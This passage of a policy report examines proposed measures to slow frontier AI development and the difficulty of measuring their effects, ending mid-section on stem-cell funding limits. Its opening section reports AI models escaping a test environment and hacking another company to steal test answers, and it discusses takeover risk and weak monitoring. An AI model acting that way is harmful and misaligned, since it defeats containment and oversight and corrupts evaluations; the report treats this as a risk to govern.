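# Testing measures that slow AI development for side effects before they are used

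## What pacing measures are and why they are hard to test

A pacing measure is a rule, agreement or voluntary step meant to delay when developers build artificial intelligence (AI) above some level of capability. The term became common in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for such a delay. Proposals since then range from a temporary halt on training new models to a monthly limit on the danger each company may create. Supporters want time for safety research and oversight to catch up with the technology. Opponents expect a delay to give China the lead or protect large companies from smaller rivals. Nobody has tried these measures at scale, so both sides are relying on predictions.

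### How companies build frontier models

The frontier means the most capable AI models, including those a company uses only internally. Building one takes compute, meaning chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that powers them. During training, the chips adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well on a vast stock of text and practice problems. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the same chips whether the user is a customer or one of the company's researchers. Companies also use compute for experiments, often smaller training runs that show whether an idea is worth trying at full scale. Chips can't be used for training or experiments while they are serving customers, and several pacing proposals rely on that trade-off.

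Better ideas also raise capability, because an improved training method or cleaner data gets more out of the same hardware. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, gives a guess that such software improvements drove about half of all progress over the preceding five years.

Until recently people supplied nearly all the ideas and wrote nearly all the code in AI research. Engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Its evidence that AI can do the engineering is fairly strong. The length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a person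 would need, has been doubling roughly every seven months. The evidence on taste is thinner. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent performance improvement, while two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days achieved 23 per cent. That was a single project, and it had a score to aim at. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

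Automated AI research, the use of AI models to do the research that produces the next models, raises fears of sudden acceleration because each better model makes a better researcher. A company has to find and hire more human researchers, but if its models do the research, it can run more copies as long as it has the chips. In the complete version, which the companies call recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds its own successor without human help. The speaker at Anthropic thought software progress might then run ten times faster, but also listed what could prevent this: good ideas get harder to find, each new model needs training from scratch, and experiments need compute no matter how many researchers are available to run them. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, says nobody knows how progress behaves once research talent far exceeds the compute available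 to it, and that the process could fizzle out for lack of chips or "go vertical".

People disagree about whether AI progress has already sped up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation. The Institute for Progress reported that Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, had seen no recent speed-up as of August. In November, Epoch's newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend, but one model's result doesn't show what caused it.

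Speed matters to safety because defences take time to build. The Institute for Progress worries that new offensive abilities, in biology for instance, could arrive before anyone has a countermeasure, and that a company's private models could become far more capable than those available to the public. It also fears loss of control, of which there is already a case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a swarm of more capable AI agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet.

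### What counts as pacing

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" within some jurisdiction. Anyone claiming that a measure has worked therefore has to specify a capability level, a place and a date, as well as a baseline, the date on which developers would have reached that level without the measure.

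A measure that delays the release of a finished model could work as intended without slowing AI development, because the company can still train its next model and use the withheld one to help. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, seems to have had this distinction between release and development in mind when he endorsed Amodei's September essay. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

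A permanent ban goes further than a pacing measure, which accepts that developers may eventually build the technology and changes when they do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A temporary pause is a pacing measure. The statement that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, introduced in October 2025 is harder to classify. Its signatories, more than 50,000 according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it, with no fixed end date.

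People use "pacing" to mean different things. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while the AI Futures Project puts a halt first on its list of pacing measures.

### Four options and a conditional rule

The AI Futures Project published its list in August 2026, shortly after the staff letter, and called the proposals tentative. It wrote them for the US government to impose on US companies.

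The simplest pacing measure is a temporary pause. Companies could use their compute only to run inference for outside customers and would have to leave idle whatever they could not sell, so they would have none for training. The government could order this almost at once, and the group sees it as a stopgap.

A looser version sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. An inspector would struggle to separate safety research from capability research because most research is a mixture of both, so the group would have companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capability work would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. The safety minimum would start at perhaps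 5 per cent, so that little is lost if companies waste it, and rise as the rules are shown to work. Auditors with deep access would check the shares, and the government would measure model capabilities and adjust the minimums.

Another option restricts which models can do AI research, rather than how compute is used. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but it has more effect when progress is fast and the old model is far behind. In the group's modelling, progress is therefore faster than under the minimum shares at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. The group also favours the rule because it would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends, and because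 the public would probably get each model before the company could use it for AI research. It suggests that sceptics of recursive self-improvement might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

Given time to prepare, the group would most like to cap risk itself, for example at a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month at each company. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger for a coming period, and the government would average their estimates. The 1 per cent figure assumes a "takeoff", the period from the Automated Coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering, to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut that to about 40 per cent with the US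 still ahead of China, which averages roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. This calculation works for a takeoff of about eighteen months, over which three companies at 1 per cent would accumulate a risk of about 42 per cent. But a slowdown lengthens takeoff, and over thirty months the same 40 per cent total would need a cap nearer 0.6 per cent. The group concedes that even 1 per cent is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

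The group would begin with the pause, move to either the minimum shares or the nine-month lag, and finish with the risk cap. Its members are confident that aggressive pacing should start at around the Automated Coder stage, but they disagree about whether to start now. Their median forecasts for that stage run from 2027 to 2030. They point out that a fixed compute share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is least useful. A risk cap puts the delay where the danger is, but it depends on the judgement of assessors. Companies will lobby those assessors, and a hostile government could turn them against a company it dislikes. Compute shares are cruder and easier to check, but companies would look for ways round them too.

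The Institute for Progress considers "pacing" a vague word and proposes an "if-then" version. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move chips and staff from that activity into either spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The proposal's appeal is partly political, because people who disagree about whether a dangerous speed-up will ever come can agree on what to do if it does. But the rule is hard to evaluate because it changes little until a company crosses a threshold, so years of smooth operation would reveal almost nothing about how it performs once triggered.

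### From the staff letter to the November essay

The staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi, who endorsed the text, said he thought this distinction let so many people sign. OpenAI and Anthropic officially backed the letter. Critics replied that China would not wait, that the companies could stop if they were worried, and that incumbents always like rules that keep others out.

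Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, which sets out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company with employee-like access, which Anthropic adopted on its own; coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella voiced support, while Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia has dismissed AI risks as overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called the worry a hoax. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, told the companies to go ahead and slow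 down without asking anyone's permission. In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesperson responded to Amodei's call to keep advanced chips from China by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

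On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord is not legally binding and commits their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

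Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. The plan includes risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one, except for safety work. It would also block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute but gives no values for them. Anthropic also delayed training its own next model. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might get there first. thezvi objected that this is an argument against a one-sided halt, and asked whether Amodei would favour a pause that bound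 everyone.

### Why nobody can run a trial

Researchers test a drug by giving it to randomly chosen patients and a placebo to the rest. With enough patients, chance differences between the groups average out, and one patient's pill has no effect on another's blood pressure. If the drug turns out to be harmful, the researchers stop giving it.

A pacing measure has no control group. The United States either adopts it or does not, so researchers can only estimate what would have happened otherwise. Comparing progress before and after adoption is a poor substitute, because researchers already disagree about whether progress was speeding up beforehand. A measure that began just as automated research took off could halve the pace of progress and still appear to have sped it up.

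A government also cannot learn much by regulating some companies and comparing them with the rest. The AI Futures Project's own example has only three companies at the frontier, too few for differences in talent, money and luck to even out. Those companies also watch each other, and the letter's signatories say that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If one company pauses and an unregulated rival speeds up in response, the gap between them will make the pause look very effective, although progress at the frontier may have hardly slowed. If the rival had relied partly on the paused company's published methods and models, it would slow down too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

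The AI Futures Project argues that its risk cap can't rely on checks made afterwards, because a single failure could be irreversible, so assessors have to estimate the danger in advance. A year without catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the risk was low. A company that kept to a 1 per cent monthly risk would get through a year without catastrophe about 89 per cent of the time, and one running three times that risk would still do so about 69 per cent of the time.

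Critics of pacing also worry about irreversible losses. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. Lifting the moratorium would not necessarily win the lead back. Delay would also mean more deaths if AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers expect. Amodei, who wants the slowdown, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later.

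## How to tell whether a measure has slowed anything

A pacing measure reduces danger only if it changes something that AI research uses, such as compute, staff or AI assistants, and that change slows progress. The delay also has to come at a level of capability where extra time is worth having, and somebody has to use that time in a way that reduces the danger. Any of these steps can fail. Companies may follow a rule exactly while progress continues at its old speed, and a real delay does little for safety if nobody uses the extra time.

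### From rule to risk

Compliance is the easiest part to check. For example, under the proposed minimum shares of compute for outside customers and safety research, auditors would count chip-hours and confirm that the work a company books as customer inference really serves customers. The AI Futures Project would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since either would let them turn customer inference into training data for the next model.

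How much the shares slow progress depends partly on the spillover from safety research. The shares officially leave 5 per cent of compute for making models more capable, but the group's modelling assumes that the spillover is equivalent to another 5 per cent, which would double the real allowance. Nobody has measured the spillover, so an evaluator would have to infer it by comparing the capabilities of each company's best model, including any it had not released, with the baseline month by month.

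The delay at capability level L is T₁(L) − T₀(L), where T₁ is the date on which developers reach that level under the measure and T₀ is the baseline date. One rule can delay different levels by different amounts, so two people who report different delays can both be right. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

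To see whether anyone used the time gained, an evaluator can count the staff who moved to safety work, the compute they had and the security holes they closed. These counts measure effort, and results would be better evidence. For example, testers can check whether hired attackers can still steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or whether a company's monitoring catches misbehaviour planted as a test. Assessors can only estimate how much the risk itself has fallen.

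### Yardsticks and their faults

Compute shares are the simplest indicator of a slowdown but the least direct, because they track the inputs to research rather than its results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more hardware, has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute it used. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it should matter. But a regulator who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress of the past few years.

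The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's merged benchmark score, measures output, and the AI Futures Project suggests that a government could use something like it to tighten or loosen the compute minimums. Epoch can score only the models it can test, which excludes companies' internal ones. METR was able to include internal models by working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and using the company's own version of the index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because METR counted models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate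 the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

A time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is easier to picture than an index score. The seven-month doubling time describes 2019 to 2025 as a whole. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the test that METR revised in January 2026, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

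Part of that change comes from the test itself. METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the new version gave a steeper trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives this as one reason two forecasters at the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. A regulator who tied a rule to time horizons would have to decide what to do when the test changed.

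No one knows which time horizon is dangerous. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought necessary, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers, and it also looks at revenue. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

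Companies' own data on automated research come closest to tracking what a pacing measure is supposed to slow. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so if they give the agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while research speeds up.

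Staff impressions are weaker evidence still. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that AI made them around twelve times as productive. METR's estimate for the company as a whole was about two times. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

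Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, an issue of the thezvi newsletter, that OpenAI has also suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The measure is hard to dispute, but it leaves out whatever the later stages add.

Most of these figures reach the public only if a company lets them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*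 (2026). This is a fair concern, and it applies to any pacing measure whose evaluators need to explain what they found. Access still makes a difference. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The moving baseline

Even with an agreed metric of AI progress, an evaluator would have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without the measure. The obvious method is to extend the earlier trend, but that trend can change without regulation. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent that October. Epoch notes that both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before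 answering, and with the laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

Two credible indicators therefore disagree by six months about when progress accelerated, and by a factor of two about how much. If a government had introduced a rule in April 2024 that cut growth in the index by 40 per cent, the index would still have risen about 14 per cent faster than it had before that month, and the rule would have looked ineffective. A measure can also be wrongly credited with a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending, and a measure introduced shortly before then would appear to have caused it.

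Small effects can't be detected. The top score on Epoch's index rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about one point a month. At that pace, a six-week delay lowers the top score by about a point and a half, while Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro is nearly seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. The top score also moves only when a company releases something better, so a model that comes out a month late for commercial reasons looks the same as one that a regulator held up. A trend line through many models averages out some of this error. But Infobae reports that METR, with a year of data and Anthropic's unreleased models, could still only put the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. METR also noted that the period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

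Forecasts are also an unsteady baseline. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. If a pacing measure started now and full automation arrived in June 2028, the measure would seem to have brought it forward by half a year judged by Kokotajlo's August forecast, but to have delayed it by at least half a year judged by the November one. A government can't avoid this uncertainty, but it can write down the yardstick, the level and the forecast before the measure begins, so that nobody picks the most flattering baseline afterwards.

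### What slower compute growth would do

When a measure's effect can't be observed, a model of how research works can supply an estimate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model of what happens if AI companies can't keep increasing their compute at the current rate. They were considering financial limits, but a rule that restrained compute growth would act on the same input.

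In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If compute grows steadily for long enough, the growth of algorithms settles into a fixed proportion to it, and the whole model reduces to one line:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

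Here c is a constant that the paper estimates from OpenAI's record, since both quantities have grown at a roughly constant rate. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. This result depends on the paper's stated assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so more researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

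For c to stay constant, the time horizon has to respond to training compute in the same way at every scale. The authors tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in size. If c is constant, each family should fall on a straight line in a logarithmic plot of horizon against compute, and the lines should have the same slope. The data mostly fit this pattern. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95 per cent after the authors corrected for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the authors do not regard two families as decisive. More importantly for pacing, the test covers only how a finished model's ability depends on training compute, so it cannot show that compute alone limits the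 discovery of better algorithms.

The forecast then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With these projections, AI would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. Including the flattening in the forecast increased the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven.

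Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if human researchers matter as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if only compute mattered, so the forecast hardly changes. The restriction would have less effect if the workforce consisted mostly of copies of a model and grew tenfold a year while compute grew four-and-a-half-fold. With the same coefficients, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by only about 29 per cent, and progress would still be slightly faster than with human staff and no restriction.

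The example is crude, because copies of a model need chips, so a limit on compute would also limit how many copies a company can run. But better software lets each chip do more, and METR's findings suggest that AI labour already matters. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that AI's own help accounted for roughly 80 per cent of it. Growth in compute for experiments might explain some of the rest. Even so, as AI takes over more of the research, an estimate of delay based on compute alone looks more like an upper limit.

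### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's own slowdown is the best example so far of one that someone has tried to evaluate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay in which the company says it postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, "by at least six weeks". It did so to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

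Outsiders can't confirm that anything moved because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. The author still believes there was some delay, since Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned one of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That is reasonable evidence for a delay, but not for its length.

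Anthropic used the delay for safety and security work. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

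Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even a week would be a small part of the delay.

Most of the delay disappears because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Researchers keep running experiments with the same AI assistants as before, and pretraining benefits from what they learn in the meantime. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a margin of error from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. At the central estimate, six weeks of research would make the postponed run about 16 per cent more efficient. The company can also run experiments on the chips it had set aside for training.

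Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research does more than delaying a single training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effect accumulates because the wait keeps the newest and best assistant out of the research each time there is one, whereas a single late training run leaves all the existing assistants at work.

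In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during the wait with the company's best deployed AI model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their figures fit Lifland's, but both come from the same forecasting model, so they are not independent evidence.

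The estimate of two to three days also leaves out some of what Anthropic did. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, objected that this "isn't just a delay", because the company is also moving a significant number of researchers away from capabilities. Losing more than 100 people, some of them senior, could slow research in a way that postponing a run does not. Amodei's stated aim was also to make the model safer rather than to delay it. Better protection for its weights is useful if it is ready before the model exists, even if the model is only three days late. On that view, the measures should be judged by whether the next model is less dangerous than it would have been in November, which can't be determined by measuring speed.

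### Measuring the danger itself

The AI Futures Project describes the pace of progress as an imperfect proxy for risk and proposes a monthly cap on risk itself. Outside assessors, mostly at METR, have begun estimating risk at the leading companies. METR's pilot exercise, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looked at the danger of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' wishes. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

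In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

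If limited ability kept the risk low in July, the finding offers little reassurance about a more capable model, and assessors would have to start again with each advance. They would also have to be much more precise, because a cap of 1 per cent a month is useful only if they can tell 1 per cent from 3. METR had some of the best access that any outsider has had to a frontier company, but it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

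## Displacement, rebound and backfire: definitions and measured cases

The gross delay is the delay a pacing measure causes at the companies it regulates. It can overstate the delay to AI development worldwide, because some of the work may go ahead at companies outside the rule, and the regulated companies may speed up once the rule ends. The net delay is the gross delay minus both effects.

### What the terms mean

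Displacement happens when a measure causes restricted activity to move to another place, company, method or time. If a foreign laboratory was going to double its research staff anyway, its growth is not displacement, even if it overtakes every regulated company. Displacement can be welcome. A virologist who loses funding for work on a live virus and studies a harmless part of it instead has moved to another method, which may be what the regulator wanted.

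Rebound is faster progress after a slowdown ends, which recovers part of the delay. If a company postpones a training run from November to January, it has displaced the run in time. It rebounds only if it then progresses faster than it would have without the delay, for instance because unused chips or ideas piled up in the meantime (an overhang). Energy economists use "rebound" for the extra driving or heating people do when efficiency makes it cheaper, and "backfire" for cases where the extra use exceeds the saving.

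In this report, a measure backfires when a side effect leaves the measure's aim worse served than if nobody had acted. If a pacing measure doubled the price of AI services, customers would suffer, but the measure would have backfired only if dangerous AI also arrived sooner or became more dangerous. The higher price is an ordinary cost that supporters have to weigh against the benefit. A measure that simply fails changes nothing, perhaps because companies ignore it or because it forbids something nobody was doing.

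In the simplest bookkeeping,

net delay = gross delay − time lost to displacement − time lost to rebound

If a rule delays regulated companies by ten months, but displaced work offsets two of those months and rebound offsets three, the net delay is five months. Plain failure means that the gross delay, before these offsets, is zero. When delay is the aim, a rule backfires if the net delay is negative.

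The sociologist Robert Merton gave an early systematic account of such effects in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He didn't assume that unanticipated consequences were bad, and he attributed many of them to ignorance and error. He thought people sometimes want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so made the forecast less accurate.

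Merton also noted that such effects are hard to study because it is difficult to show that an action caused what followed, and because people may later change their account of what they intended. Both problems arise in judging whether a pacing measure succeeded or backfired, so its aim, as well as the baseline, should be recorded beforehand.

### Measures from policing and climate policy

Criminologists have long studied displacement because an obvious objection to policing one street more heavily is that burglars will go round the corner. In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from an area A where the police act, a surrounding buffer zone B where displaced crime would probably go, and a control area C that follows the general trend. With 0 for the period before the scheme and 1 for the period after it,

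WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole city. If the scheme worked, the denominator is negative, because crime in A fell relative to the control area. A negative quotient then means that crime in the buffer zone rose, which suggests displacement. A positive quotient means that crime fell there too, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. At −1 the displaced crime cancels the gain, and below −1 the scheme has backfired. If crime in A didn't fall, the quotient is meaningless because there was no gain to displace.

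For example, suppose A and B each start with 100 burglaries and C with 200. Afterwards A has 70, B has 106 and C still has 200. The quotient is −0.2, meaning that displacement offset a fifth of the reduction in A. If burglaries in C had risen to 212, the quotient would be zero, because the 6 per cent rise in the buffer zone would match the rise in the control area. The buffer zone count is the same in both cases, so displacement can't be identified without the control area.

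*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of schemes that make crimes harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the two, displacement was usually smaller than the original gain. So displacement is not inevitable, and it is usually only partial, at least for crimes of this kind. AI developers have much more money than opportunistic burglars and stronger reasons to carry on, so the 26 per cent figure does not indicate how often a measure to slow AI development would displace work.

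Climate economists measure displacement with the carbon leakage rate, which is the rise in emissions that a policy causes outside the countries that adopt it, divided by the fall inside them. If a group of countries cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 million tonnes as a result, the rate is 14 per cent. A rate above 100 per cent would be a backfire, since total emissions would rise.

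Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies in 2014 and found leakage rates of roughly 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14. Most of these studies used economic models, in which the researcher chooses the baseline. In a 2019 study, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan looked at trade data for European manufacturing and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. However, permits had been cheap for years and many factories got theirs free. Companies have little reason to move under a mild policy, so low leakage in that case is weak evidence of how much a strict policy would cause.

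### The stem-cell restrictions

Restrictions on scientific research are a closer comparison for AI. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced limits on federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. The limits did not apply to private or state money.

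Whether this policy counted as a restriction depends on the baseline. It was looser than past practice, because the federal government had never funded such research before. But it was stricter than the rules under which the previous administration had invited applications, and scientists had expected funding to follow.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted the papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, as a measure of the research that built on them. They compared citing papers by authors in the United States with those by authors elsewhere, before and after 2001. To allow for anything that affected American biology in general, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off that American laboratories had pioneered in 1998. It was about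 as exciting as stem cells, and the policy didn't apply to it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two comparisons.

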